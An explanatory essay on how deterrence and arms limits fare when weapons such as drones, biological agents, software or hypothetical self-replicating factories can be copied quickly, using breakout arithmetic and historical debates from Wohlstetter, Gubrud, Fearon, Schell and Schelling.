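# Weapons that are cheap to replicate: deterrence, arms limits and the record of proliferation

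## What deterrence and arms limits depend on

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the potential attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. An arms limit is an agreed ceiling, possibly zero, on a weapon or capability. Strategists gave both ideas their present form in the two decades after 1945, mainly with nuclear weapons in mind. Those weapons were costly, took years to build and belonged to a few known governments. Drones, biological weapons and malicious software differ on some or all of these points because their makers can copy them faster or more cheaply. How much of the older thinking still applies is disputed.

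### The basic terms

A state deters by punishment when it threatens retaliation that would harm the attacker more than the attack would benefit it, as a nuclear power does when it promises to answer a strike on its cities in kind. It deters by denial when it persuades the attacker that the attack will fail, or will succeed only with unacceptable losses. For instance, good disease surveillance and a fast medical response make a biological attack less worth attempting, and Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, counts them among the few measures that seem to carry no offsetting danger. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of lecture notes, calls the distinction between punishment and denial perhaps the most significant in the academic literature. According to *What Deters and Why* (2018), a RAND study, some of the classic theorists thought denial was more persuasive, because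 an attacker can count the defences in its way but has to guess whether the victim will carry out a threat to punish it.

Deterrence by punishment works only if a country can still retaliate after being attacked. Assured retaliation is the ability to strike back with unacceptable force after absorbing an attack. Missile submarines that an enemy cannot find at sea provide this ability. In the foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), the economist Thomas Schelling recalls that an American committee identified the need for it only in 1957, twelve years into the nuclear era. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, then argued against the common belief that a few bombs on each side would keep the peace. A journalist had supposed that ten obsolete American bombers, each with a hydrogen bomb, would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter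 put the odds of one of those bombers surviving a massed attack at about one in a million, even if the Americans kept them in very strong shelters at ten separate places.

Crisis stability means that no party gains much by striking first. A missile with ten warheads in a fixed silo undermines it, because an enemy can hope to destroy all ten with one or two of its own. An enemy has no such opportunity when the same warheads are on a hidden submarine. Arms-race stability means that no party gains much by building faster than its rival. It was missing in 1962, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that American planners had examined a first strike during the Berlin crisis the previous summer. Fear for the survival of his forces seems to have helped persuade him to send missiles to Cuba and to order a large build-up of long-range missiles.

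James Acton, who cites these decisions in a chapter of Colby and Gerson, treats crisis stability and arms-race stability as one problem on different timescales. A state that fears losing its weapons can fire them within minutes, raise their alert level within hours or days, move them within months, or build more over several years. Quick copying would cut the time needed to build more from years to weeks or less, so an arms race could start and finish during a single crisis.

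States accept arms limits partly to calm such fears. The New START treaty capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons entirely. Breakout means leaving a limit, openly or in secret, to gain an advantage before others respond. North Korea, for example, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a nuclear device in October 2006. Breakout time is the time between deciding to break out and achieving a militarily useful result. The important figure for other states is the response window, the time they have to act after detecting a breakout and before it becomes decisive. If a secret programme becomes decisive after twelve months and its rivals detect it after nine, they have three months to respond.

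They might use those months to draw on their capacity to rebuild: the people, plants and materials that let a state produce a weapon it does not now hold. Writers also call this capacity "reconstitution" or a "virtual arsenal". Japan, with its stocks of plutonium and its space rockets, is the usual example. Much of this capacity is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. For example, a plant that enriches uranium for power reactors can also enrich it for weapons.

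### When a threat of punishment works

The condition for deterrence by punishment fits on one line:

p × C > G

Here p is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and carries out the punishment, C is the harm the punishment would do to the attacker, and G is what the attacker would gain by attacking. If the punishment would do 100 units of harm and the attack would bring 20 units of gain, the threat works as long as p is above one in five. All three quantities are the attacker's estimates, so a defence does not deter an attacker who is unaware of it, however strong it looks to its owner.

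Cold War strategists could rely on this inequality because five conditions held, or governments worked to make them hold. There were few actors, the actors were known, they feared loss, their forces could survive a first strike, and the balance between them changed little from one assessment to the next.

The number of actors affects p because it affects attribution, the task of establishing who carried out an attack. Nye (2017), in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, points out that only nine states have nuclear weapons and that the isotopic traces of their materials are fairly well known, whereas any number of states, groups or individuals can write or buy a few lines of malicious code. If ten parties are equally likely culprits, a victim who picks one to punish has a one in ten chance of being right, which is too low for the threat to deter in the example above.

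*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) found that when attacks are hard to attribute, deterring any one party depends on how all the others behave. In its model, a defender faces several potential attackers and sees only a noisy signal of whether an attack took place and who was behind it. She benefits from retaliating against the guilty party but loses by retaliating against an innocent one. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender who detects an attack suspects that party more and the others less. She therefore retaliates less readily against the others, and they attack more. American authorities believe that Russian military intelligence exploited this in 2018, when it attacked the opening of the Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses.

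Misattribution can also lead a government to attack the wrong country. In 1998 American investigators blamed Iraq for intrusions into military networks, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before it learned that the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Baliga and colleagues show that better detection can weaken deterrence if the additional attacks it catches are hard to attribute. Still, p is not zero for every cyberattack. Nye treats attribution as a matter of degree. A government can add human intelligence to its technical evidence, and an attacker never knows how well it has hidden its identity.

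Deterrence also requires a punishment that would hurt the attacker. C is large for a government that could lose its cities, its economy and its hold on power, but it may be close to zero for a small group with no territory. G includes both the prize and whatever the attacker expects to lose by holding back, because an attacker weighs attacking against its other options. According to *What Deters and Why*, Soviet leaders invaded Afghanistan in 1979 mainly because they feared losing a client state, and that fear led them to play down the risks of the invasion.

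According to Wohlstetter, a retaliatory force must not only survive a first strike but also receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences, and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. If the force has a four in five chance of succeeding at each of these five stages, and the stages are independent, it completes its strike about one time in three.

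The easiest condition to overlook is that each state must know roughly what its rivals have, because a state that cannot see this tends to assume the worst. The American nuclear stockpile grew from 428 weapons in 1951 to 1,169 in 1953, according to figures in Colby and Gerson. It was doubling about every seventeen months, so a year-old estimate was still a rough guide, but a stock that doubled every month would be about four thousand times larger after a year. Some advances are also harder to see than others. Chyba notes that a missile-defence system needs tests that rivals can watch, while a government's progress in cyber weapons or AI may stay hidden until it uses them, or even afterwards.

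Deterrence by denial avoids some of these requirements, because a defender who can blunt an attack does not need to know who would launch it or whether the attacker has anything to lose.

### The cost of the first weapon and the cost of the next

A "cheap" weapon can have a low fixed cost, which is the cost of becoming able to make it at all, or a low marginal cost, which is the cost of each further copy.

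Nuclear weapons have a very high fixed cost and a much lower marginal one. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the United States spent $20 billion in 1996 dollars through August 1945 and built four devices, or $5 billion apiece. Brookings' *What Nuclear Weapons Delivery Systems Really Cost* puts later American nuclear bombs at roughly $4.9 million each, about a thousandth as much. That figure spreads research and testing over the whole production run, so one more bomb probably cost less. Delivery can cost far more than the bomb. A B-2 bomber, which carries up to sixteen, cost $2.6 billion.

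Later states could develop nuclear weapons for less than the first nuclear state had spent. *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, an American intelligence estimate released in 2026, put the cost of a minimal programme at $140–180 million up to the first detonation, and $20–30 million a year after that to produce one or two weapons a year. According to the same estimate, costs would rise steeply for larger programmes.

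The fixed cost is lower for biological weapons, though how much lower is contested. Chyba observes that the cost of biotechnology is falling exponentially, but a new programme needs more than equipment and services. It also needs tacit knowledge, which is skill gained through practice that written instructions do not convey. Once a programme has this skill, it can produce more of a weapon at comparatively little cost.

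Small drones are cheap to start making because civilian industry already mass-produces the motors, cameras and batteries. Each drone still takes parts and labour, so a thousand cost roughly a thousand times as much as one, minus any savings from large-scale production. Copying software costs almost nothing, but a copied program may not work as a weapon, because defenders patch the flaws it relies on. Nye also notes that attackers cannot be certain when a cyberattack will take effect, how far it will reach or how long it will last.

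In a contest, each side's marginal cost matters mainly relative to the other's. Wohlstetter observed that a defender who built one more airfield to disperse bombers paid far more than the attacker paid to deliver one more weapon against it. A plant that makes inexpensive bombs may still make them slowly.

### More copies or more holders

Cheap replication can therefore do harm by letting one party make many more copies quickly, or by letting many more parties have the weapon. Marginal cost and speed of production determine how many copies a holder can make, and fixed cost determines how many holders there can be. Nuclear weapons show that one holder can build a large arsenal even when few states have the weapon. The United States had more than a thousand within eight years of its first test, yet more than seventy years after that test only nine states had any.

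A party that multiplies its arsenal before its rival responds can destroy more of the rival's forces in a first strike. That lowers the chance of retaliation and raises the expected gain from attacking, even if everyone knows who the attacker would be. The rival can protect itself with forces that survive a first strike, early warning of a buildup, and the capacity to match it. When many parties hold a weapon, deterrence can fail even if none of them has more than a few copies, because the victim of an attack has more suspects and it is more likely that one of the holders has little to lose. Remedies for this include better attribution, control over materials and skills, and defences that work against any attacker.

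The same technology can bring both dangers, but one may reduce the other. Chyba points out that rapid diffusion may reduce the first mover's advantage. If a weapon spreads to every major power at once, each has less room to race ahead of the others, but there are more actors to worry about.

Four positions on cheap replication compete:

- Fast production makes an arms limit unstable, since a cheat can build a decisive lead before the others respond.
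- The ability to rebuild deters cheating: a party that breaks out must expect its rivals to rearm and leave it no better off.
- Governments have to prevent a cheap weapon from spreading, because no threat will deter everyone who might come to hold it.
- Demand decides who arms, and cost matters less, because many of those who could have a given weapon do not want it.

Their disagreement depends on when a faster buildup becomes a race, whether rivals can detect cheating in time to respond, whether governments can keep the means of making a weapon scarce, and whether defence catches up once attack becomes cheap. Proposals to limit AI also raise the question of whether an agreement can last while the computing power available to all parties keeps growing.

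## The argument that fast production makes a limit unstable

If one party to an arms limit can cheat and build a decisive lead before the others respond, every party has a reason to start building first, even if they would all prefer that nobody did.

Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) took this reasoning furthest. It is mainly about the molecular assembler, a hypothetical microscopic machine that would build objects, including copies of itself, molecule by molecule. Assemblers do not exist. The Nobel laureate Richard Smalley questioned whether anyone could make one, and Kosal, in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology*, a study for the US military, found that the new class of weapons proponents expected had yet to appear. But Gubrud's argument depends only on the assembler being a means of production that can make more of itself, so that its numbers grow by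 doubling.

### The pressure to start first

Gubrud supposed that an assembler might copy itself in as little as fifteen minutes. Within hours, the assemblers would use up the available materials and energy. They would also build larger machinery to produce weapons, and the whole buildup could take about a day. Early assemblers would be slower and need special surroundings, such as vats of fluid.

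Each cycle a country missed would roughly double its rival's forces relative to its own. At fifteen minutes a cycle, a country that started an hour late would be four cycles behind and would face a force sixteen times as strong as its own. Gubrud thought a ratio of only a few to one might be enough to assure a successful surprise attack, so neither side could safely wait to see what the other was doing.

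A country that expected to lose an open race would have the most reason to begin early and in secret. If its enemy found out, the country might feel compelled to use its lead before the lead disappeared. An established power that saw a competitor catching up fast might attack to keep from being overtaken. In either case, the advantage of building faster creates an incentive to strike first, so the loss of arms-race stability also means the loss of crisis stability.

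Gubrud applied the same reasoning to factories run by artificial intelligence. During the Cold War, he argued, people limited military production more than materials or technology did. They got tired, went home, made mistakes and resisted the burden of an endless arms race. An AI system that could replace human minds in everything from mining to battle planning would remove that limit, and each new copy would not need twenty years of education. No country has an industry that runs without people. In principle, such an industry could build another like itself and so grow by doubling, though Gubrud expected the cycle to be much slower than for assemblers.

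Gubrud thought it very unlikely that states able to build so much so cheaply would hold their arsenals far below what they could easily afford. Some of his own evidence points the other way. He judged that the United States and the Soviet Union could have made several times as many nuclear weapons as they did without an intolerable burden on their economies, and that they saw no reason to. But that gap is much smaller than the hundredfold or thousandfold gap that assemblers would open, and neither superpower had to fear that the other would close it overnight.

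### How large a lead a cheat gains

Suppose that two parties each hold L weapons under an agreed limit. One begins to build in secret, and the other begins to respond D months later. If the cheat makes r weapons a month, its advantage at the moment the rival responds is

ratio = (L + rD) / L

If a cheating state builds 50 weapons a month and the delay is six months, it adds 300 weapons. Under a limit of 1,000, it then has 1,300 weapons to its rival's 1,000, a ratio of 1.3 to 1. Under a limit of 100, it has 400 to its rival's 100, a ratio of 4 to 1.

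The ratio shrinks once the rival builds at the same rate, because the gap stays at 300 while both totals grow. If both sides started at the limit of 100, another year of building by both would bring the totals to 1,000 and 700, a ratio of about 1.4 to 1.

The result is different when the cheat's stock doubles every d months:

ratio = 2^(D/d)

If stocks double every month and the rival takes six months to respond, the side that cheats will have 64 times as many weapons as its rival, whatever the limit was. Under a limit of 1,000 it would have 64,000 weapons against 1,000, and under a limit of 100 it would have 6,400 against 100. The ratio stays at 64 to 1 after the rival starts building, because both stocks then double at the same pace.

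Reppy and Kelleher (2017), in *Stability at Low Nuclear Numbers*, argue that stability over a long period of disarmament requires self-correcting relationships, in which a disturbance sets off reactions that restore the balance. A rival's response restores the balance when weapons are produced at a steady rate, but when their number keeps doubling, the response only keeps the gap from widening, until some resource runs out.

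Suppose each side starts with 100 weapons and has materials for 102,400. The cheat reaches its ceiling in month 10, when the rival has 1,600. The cheat's advantage then falls to 16 to 1 in month 12 and 4 to 1 in month 14, and the two sides are level in month 16. For a year, from month 2 to month 14, the cheat has at least four times as many weapons as its rival.

The advantage from a head start depends on the length of the delay relative to the doubling time. If the stock takes a year to double, a six-month head start gives a ratio of only 1.4 to 1. The American nuclear stockpile of the early 1950s, which doubled about every seventeen months, would have given about 1.3 to 1. A fast automated industry might behave like an assembler and a slow one like the weapons plants of the 1950s, so the label "self-replicating" is of little use without a doubling time.

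The formula also assumes that both sides start with equal means of production. If two countries each held 100 weapons but one had ten times as many factories able to copy themselves, they would still count as equal under a limit that covered only finished weapons.

### When a lead makes a first strike possible

A ratio of 4 to 1 is dangerous only if it allows the cheat to destroy most of what the rival could fire back. If each attacking weapon destroys its target with probability k, and the attacker spreads its weapons evenly, then

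survivors = L × (1 − k)^ratio

When k is one half, each additional weapon aimed at a target halves the target's chance of survival. The table shows how many of the rival's weapons would survive if the cheat attacked after a six-month head start and fired all its weapons.

| How the cheat builds | Limit | Ratio | Rival's weapons left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not cheat | 1,000 | 1 to 1 | 500 |
| Does not cheat | 100 | 1 to 1 | 50 |
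| 50 a month | 1,000 | 1.3 to 1 | about 406 |
| 50 a month | 100 | 4 to 1 | about 6 |
| Doubles every year | 1,000 | 1.4 to 1 | about 375 |
| Doubles every year | 100 | 1.4 to 1 | about 38 |
| Doubles every month | 1,000 or 100 | 64 to 1 | none |

(Nobody can aim 1.3 weapons at a target. If the cheat aimed two at 300 targets and one at each of the other 700, 425 would survive, slightly more than the smooth formula gives.)

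Six months of cheating cuts the number of surviving weapons from 500 to about 406 under the higher limit, and from 50 to about 6 under the lower one. The surviving weapons must still get through the other four stages that Wohlstetter listed for a retaliatory strike. If each weapon has a four in five chance of getting through each stage, about 166 of the 406 succeed, but only two or three of the six.

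The attacker must also consider what it will have left. Under the limit of 100, it could fire 300 weapons, leave its rival with twelve or thirteen, and keep 100 in reserve. Under the limit of 1,000, firing 1,000 of its 1,300 weapons would leave it with 300 against the rival's 500, so it would lose its lead.

These figures favor the attacker by assuming that it knows where every target is, that its weapons all arrive before the rival can launch, and that the rival has not moved or sheltered anything. It is also unclear whether the attacker would accept two or three nuclear explosions in retaliation. Two or three surviving weapons would still do enormous harm (C in the deterrence inequality) if they are nuclear and aimed at cities, but would deter nobody if they are drones or conventional missiles.

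### Why low limits are more fragile

A given amount of secret production matters more when the agreed limit is low. If the limit is zero, the first party to build a weapon has the only one, which is what troubled Thomas Schelling about a world without nuclear weapons.

Missile defences make a low limit less stable. An interceptor system able to stop ten warheads would hardly matter if 406 survived a first strike, but it could stop all of them if only six survived. Reppy and Kelleher cite the physicist George Lewis, who expects missile defences to start undermining assured retaliation when the largest nuclear powers go below about 500 weapons each, unless governments cap the spread of the defences. A state that doubted its ability to retaliate would be tempted to add warheads again. A state trying to break out could also build interceptors, which a limit on warheads would not cover.

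Putting several warheads on one launcher has a similar effect. A country that keeps its 100 warheads two to a launcher presents only 50 targets. A cheating country with 400 weapons could aim eight at each launcher and would have about a four-in-five chance of destroying them all.

Other countries also matter more at lower limits. The smaller nuclear powers apart from North Korea had between 100 and 300 weapons each when Reppy and Kelleher wrote. The United States and Russia could ignore them under a limit of 1,000 weapons each, but at 100 each the two would be no stronger than several states outside the agreement, and any of those states could upset the balance by building more. Yost lists greater vulnerability to Russian cheating among the risks of cutting both arsenals to 1,000 weapons or fewer, along with a temptation to launch missiles on warning of an attack before confirming that it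 is real.

It is not settled how low a limit can safely go. In modelling described by Blair (2010), the United States and Russia could each go down to 1,000 warheads, on no more than 500 deployed launchers, without weakening their security. The simulation was run at least a hundred times for each set of characteristics because many of the inputs were uncertain. Taking the forces off high alert helped to stabilise deterrence at that level and below it, and fairly extensive missile defences did not overturn the result. This is consistent with Lewis's warning, which applies below 500, and with the arithmetic above, in which six months of steady cheating does little damage at a limit of 1,000.

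Forsyth points out that most nuclear states had small arsenals, with about 1,000 weapons between the seven other than the United States and Russia. France kept its force comparatively small throughout the Cold War, while the Soviet Union built one many times larger. France's safety suggests that a bad ratio by itself need not invite an attack, but it is weak evidence about what a small force can do alone, because France also had a heavily armed American ally.

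### Why the rival might attack first

A country that discovers a secret buildup may go to war to stop it. This is puzzling because war destroys things that both sides want, so some peaceful division would leave each better off. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains it as a commitment problem. The country growing stronger can promise to keep its demands modest, but once it is strong it will gain by asking for more, and no court or police force can enforce that promise.

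Suppose that two states are in dispute over something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and war would destroy a fifth of the value. Fighting is therefore worth 40 to each, half of the remaining 80, so both would rather split the 100 evenly. But one is about to acquire weapons that will raise its chance of victory to 90 per cent. Fighting will then be worth 72 to it, and it will accept nothing less in a settlement, which leaves at most 28 for the other. The declining state does better to fight at once, while fighting is still worth 40 to it. As Fearon stresses, it fears the peace it would have to accept later, so it has a reason to attack even if it believes its rival never will.

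Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

B is the value of everything the two sides have to divide, now and in the future. M₁(t) is what the rising side could secure by fighting now, M₁(t+1) is what it could secure by fighting one period later, and M₂(t) is what the declining side could secure by fighting now. The factor δ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of the future. Bargaining fails when the shift in power over one period is larger than the amount the two sides save by not fighting, because the rising side would then have to promise more than it can be trusted to hand over.

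If both states care a great deal about the future, the condition reduces to

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in the rising side's chance of victory and d is the share of the value that war destroys. With d at one fifth, any rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough, and in the example it was 40.

Speed matters because the condition applies to each period separately. If the same 40 points were spread over eight rounds of bargaining, the shift would be five points a round, and the two sides could adjust their settlement after each one. Fast production is dangerous when it leaves too little time to renegotiate. The two sides can renegotiate many times during a shift that takes ten years, but they may not have time to do so even once if it takes six weeks.

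The destructiveness of war, by contrast, makes preventive war less likely. If war would destroy half of what is at stake, no shift in power is large enough to satisfy the shorter condition, because a chance of victory cannot rise by more than 100 points. The shorter condition therefore seems to rule out preventive war between nuclear powers, but it assumes that a war later would be as destructive as a war now. A lead of 64 to 1 might let the stronger side win later with almost no damage to itself or to the prize. It could then demand nearly everything, and in the general model the declining side would prefer even a very destructive war today to waiting. Gubrud's scenario is close to this worst case, since the shift in power is large and sudden and also makes the later war much less destructive.

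History gives the theory some support. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914, German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would soon let it do as it liked in the Balkans. Russia could not have reassured them by promising restraint, because nobody could have enforced the promise. Yet German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fearon concludes that fear of Russian growth made Germany more willing to take risks but did not cause the war by itself.

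Fearon also doubts that the advantage of striking first often starts a war on its own. He thinks it more often makes other quarrels harder to resolve, by narrowing the range of settlements that both sides would keep to. European leaders believed strongly in that advantage in 1914, but they had lived at peace until then with the same weapons. Governments facing an arsenal that had multiplied within a month would not have had years of peace with it to reassure them.

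The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, on the forum LessWrong, applies the commitment problem to the period before one state builds an AI system far more capable than people. It argues that there is a significant risk that other states would attack first. The reasoning applies even if the AI is not a weapon, as long as its owner would soon be able to dictate terms.

### Hidden forces, bottlenecks and visible plants

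A rival with weapons that nobody can find has little need to worry about ratios. If 40 of its 100 weapons are on submarines at sea, those 40 survive whether the attacker has 400 missiles or 6,400. Reppy and Kelleher complain that Americans spent the early 1980s worrying that a Soviet strike could destroy their land-based missiles, and hardly mentioned the submarines, which alone could have guaranteed retaliation.

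An attacker's lack of information can protect a country even if its forces are not especially well hidden. According to SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, the United States had all the weapons it needed in 1955 to attack Soviet nuclear forces, but it could not be confident of escaping a massive counter-attack, mainly because it did not know where all the targets were.

Gubrud answers that cheap production would also let the weapons factories fill the oceans with tiny sensors, so that nothing as large as a Trident missile submarine could stay hidden. The two sides' machines would mingle throughout the sea, each within reach of the other, and a surprise attack could begin everywhere at once. But by his own account, submarines become visible only when the buildup is close to saturation. They would still be safe during the first few doublings, when the cheating side is trying to turn a head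 start into a decisive lead. The answer also depends on machines as small and numerous as assemblers could make. Automated factories that produced ordinary missiles faster would not make submarines easier to find.

He considered nuclear weapons a stronger deterrent than the abstract of his paper suggests. He expected them to remain a powerful deterrent until the new machines were highly refined, and doubted that politicians would dare attack a large nuclear arsenal even then. In the longer run, he expected deep shelters, mass-produced interceptors and insect-sized saboteurs to weaken that deterrent. States that felt threatened could respond by building more nuclear weapons, which might preserve deterrence but would break an arms limit. He estimated that a country such as China or India could have tens of thousands in about a decade with existing technology, and that with assemblers the numbers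 could reach millions.

Bottlenecks are a more serious objection for any industry that resembles today's. To double an automated factory system, its owner has to double everything the system uses, including machine tools, chips, power supply and refined materials. The system can double only as fast as the slowest of these. If one of them cannot grow at all, production levels off and the cheat is back to adding 50 weapons a month. Gubrud replied that most countries have raw materials for an arsenal many times larger than any in history, and that assemblers would need little except common elements and energy. That may be right about assemblers, but AI-run factories need inputs that other factories have to make, and he conceded that their cycle would be slower.

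Large plants are also hard to conceal. Gubrud largely agreed with his critics about this and based his remedy on it. He thought a ban on using assemblers to make weapons was easy to dismiss as unverifiable. But he thought treaty partners could place monitoring equipment on each other's territory to verify a promise not to mass-produce arms or prepare facilities for doing so.

How well monitoring would work depends on the doubling time. A secret plant one-thousandth the size of the plants under inspection has to double ten times to match them. Inspectors have a decade to find it if it doubles every year, ten months if it doubles every month, and two and a half hours if it doubles every fifteen minutes. Monitoring therefore looks most promising for automated factories, which are slow and large, and least promising for advanced assemblers, which Gubrud expected to take materials from their surroundings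 and build any special facilities as they needed them. Limits on AI face a similar problem, because the computing power they would have to cover keeps growing.

Inspecting factories has an advantage over inspecting weapons because it does not reveal where a country's submarines are, although it does reveal where to bomb the factories. In 1955 the Soviet Union refused President Eisenhower's proposal that American and Soviet aircraft should be free to photograph each other's countries. Its main reason, which SIPRI finds sound, was that the flights would have given American planners the target data they lacked.

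That knowledge may help keep the peace. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) observe that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment. In their model, when rivals can see an investment perfectly, no state makes one large enough to provoke a preventive war. When an investment can stay hidden, a state may be tempted to build in secret and reveal its new strength only once it is in place, and its rivals may attack on suspicion alone. A country that can build quickly could therefore want inspectors for its own protection. Fearon makes the related point that rising states can sometimes avert an attack by giving up part of their new strength.

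Gubrud insisted that governments would have to set up such monitoring in peacetime. Once a confrontation had begun, each side would be asking an enemy that was already building weapons to accept intrusive inspections, and even a threat of force could lead states to withdraw from a weak agreement. He did not expect monitoring to last indefinitely between hostile armed states, and thought they would eventually need a common security system in place of separate arsenals.

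## The argument that the ability to rebuild deters cheating

A state that breaks out of an arms limit gains only what it can win before its rivals catch up. On this view, nobody gains much by being first to make a weapon that everyone can make quickly. Gubrud drew nearly the opposite conclusion from fast production.

### Spreading the dangerous plants

The idea is almost as old as the bomb. In March 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Lilienthal, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed that the country give up its monopoly. An international Atomic Development Authority would run everything dangerous, including uranium mines, the plants that made bomb material and research on explosives. Governments and companies could do the rest under licence. The report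 concluded that a simple agreement to outlaw the bomb would not be safe enough, even with international inspectors.

The authority's plants had to stand on some country's territory, and that country could always seize them. Lilienthal and colleagues admitted that a United Nations guard would be little more than a token. They proposed instead to spread the plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one government seized those on its soil, others could use those on theirs to keep up. They also expected a seizure to be a clear signal of warlike intent, which would give other nations time to act. To lengthen that time, they wanted the authority to keep its stocks small and, where practicable, in a form unsuitable for bombs.

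The plan was weakest during the transition, when most of the plants would still be in the United States for some years. The committee assured the US government that the country would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down. Soviet readers could draw the same conclusion, and had less reason to welcome it. The Soviet Union blocked a later version of the plan at the United Nations, so nobody found out whether the balance would have held.

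### From mobilisation bases to virtual arsenals

In 1960 the strategist Herman Kahn argued that a mobilisation base, meaning the plants and plans for expanding military production quickly, might be most valuable under an arms-control agreement. Soviet leaders considering cheating would have to expect an accelerated arms race as the penalty, and an American base ready to run one would make the penalty believable. In the deterrence inequality, the base raises p, the chance of a response, and lowers G, because any lead will be brief. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) traces what later became of Kahn's idea.

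Kahn pointed out that only a few foundries could cast a tank turret in one piece, while almost any foundry could help make a slightly worse turret in several pieces. A country that relies on rebuilding may likewise have to accept slightly worse designs that more factories can make.

But Kahn did not think a mobilisation base could support complete disarmament. He presumed that states would hide some weapons or components in case others did. If the agreement then collapsed, a state with a lead might think it was doing a public service by stopping the arms race, and the surest way to do that would be to eliminate its opponent. He preferred to keep arsenals large enough that a hidden cache would make little difference.

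In *The Abolition* (1984), the writer Jonathan Schell proposed a way to eliminate all nuclear weapons without founding a world government. His plan relied on the knowledge of how to build them, which critics of abolition usually raised as an objection because nobody can erase it. Under such a treaty, he wrote, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation." Any state that rearmed would provoke the others to do the same, returning the world to something like the old balance of terror.

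He attached demanding conditions. The treaty would let states make considerable preparations for building weapons and hold them to a defined level of readiness. Each country's capacity to rearm would have to survive any first strike. States could also keep well-tested defences against the small, untested force that a cheat might build in secret.

Michael Mazarr's "virtual nuclear arsenals", the subject of a volume he edited in 1997, would stop short of that. States would keep missiles, guidance sets, warheads and nuclear material but store them apart, and could assemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. Because they would not have to manufacture the weapons, as they would under Schell's proposal, a victim of cheating could respond sooner but would also have less warning.

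Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of deterrence, rejected this approach because he thought that only finished weapons deter and that factories cannot stop other factories from producing. He worried that an aggressor could quickly seize a city such as Hamburg before anyone had rearmed. By the time the victim had nuclear weapons again, fighting a nuclear war to get one city back would seem absurd.

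Some evidence suggests that the ability to build weapons has effects on its own. After North Korea's first nuclear test, the American secretary of state hurried to Tokyo to reaffirm the alliance, and the Japanese foreign minister then announced that Japan was not considering nuclear weapons. Ford takes this as a case of a country gaining security from weapons it did not have. But Japan gained reassurance from an ally, which is easier to get than restraint from an enemy. American governments from Clinton's to Obama's also counted on the ability to redeploy or produce warheads when they cut their forces. They still had thousands of weapons, as Kahn would have advised, so their experience is little evidence of how well that ability would work for a country with none.

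### Schelling's nervous world

Thomas Schelling discussed the role of deterrence in total disarmament in a 1962 article and returned to the subject in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009). There he complained that hardly any advocate of abolition had explained why a disarmed world would be safer, even though strategists had spent half a century studying the stability of an armed one.

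Schelling began with what it means to have the bomb. In 1976, two years after India exploded a nuclear device, he had asked whether India "had" it. He concluded that people meant India had the experts, laboratories and equipment to make a weapon, and did not much care whether a finished one was in storage. Similarly, Switzerland does not really have an army but could have one tomorrow. A useful answer would be a schedule showing how many weapons a government could have ready by a given date, and of what yield. The United States took about five years to build its first two. Schelling thought a disarmed India might need a few weeks or less, depending on how ready it kept its people and supplies. Abolition would slow every country's schedule, but any country that had once built the bomb would still have a schedule for rebuilding it.

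He was most worried about war. The world of 1939 had no nuclear weapons, and before the war was over one of the countries fighting it had invented them, built them and used them. In a future crisis, every responsible government would have to assume that the others were about to rearm, and would start rearming itself. Schelling listed several things that the first to succeed might do:

- use its first weapons on the enemy's means of rearming, keep building, and demand surrender with a growing stockpile behind the demand;
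- threaten a nuclear attack unless the enemy stops rearming and lets inspectors or saboteurs search out its people, laboratories and materials;
- attack the enemy's leadership and demand surrender at the same time;
- propose a crash "rearmament agreement", under which all sides build small deterrent forces and the inspectors who had been verifying disarmament verify those instead.

A government that chose any of the first three would see it as self-defence. Only the rearmament agreement leads to the restored balance that Schell predicted, and Schelling was clearly hesitant in offering it. He also took little comfort in a promise to answer rearmament with rearmament, because the state that answers may be hurrying to get a weapon to use against its rival's nuclear plants.

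So a dozen or so countries would keep plans to rebuild at top speed, practise them, and list each other's facilities as targets for a pre-emptive strike. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," he wrote. Ford reads this as a summary of the 1962 article and compares it with 1914, when Germany's war plan required it to win in the west before Russia had finished mobilising.

Schelling thought drastic cuts in arsenals made sense. But his 1960 paper, *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, had already treated arms control as a way to make retaliatory forces more secure and reduce the pressure to fire them quickly. By that standard, a country that replaces a hidden submarine with a factory at a known location makes itself less safe.

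### When a head start pays

A small example shows when Schell is right and when Schelling is. States A and B have no nuclear weapons. A needs T(A) months to produce its first five and B needs T(B) months, and each then makes five more every month. If B takes D months to notice that A has started, and responds at once, A will be the only armed state for

W = D + T(B) − T(A)

months. Suppose that both need six months and that B notices after one. A has its first weapons in month 6 and B in month 7, so A is alone for a month. If B's plants can survive whatever A does to them, A has that one month in which to profit from five weapons. By month 12 it has 35 weapons to B's 30, and it has turned a disarmed neighbour into a nuclear-armed enemy. Breakout has gained it very little.

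Now suppose that A needs only two months. If it starts first, it is the only armed state for five months and has 25 weapons before B has any. Even if B started first and A noticed a month later, A would be armed three months before B. The slower state therefore has no reason to start an open race, but it has a strong reason to hide a few weapons in advance or find ways to rebuild faster.

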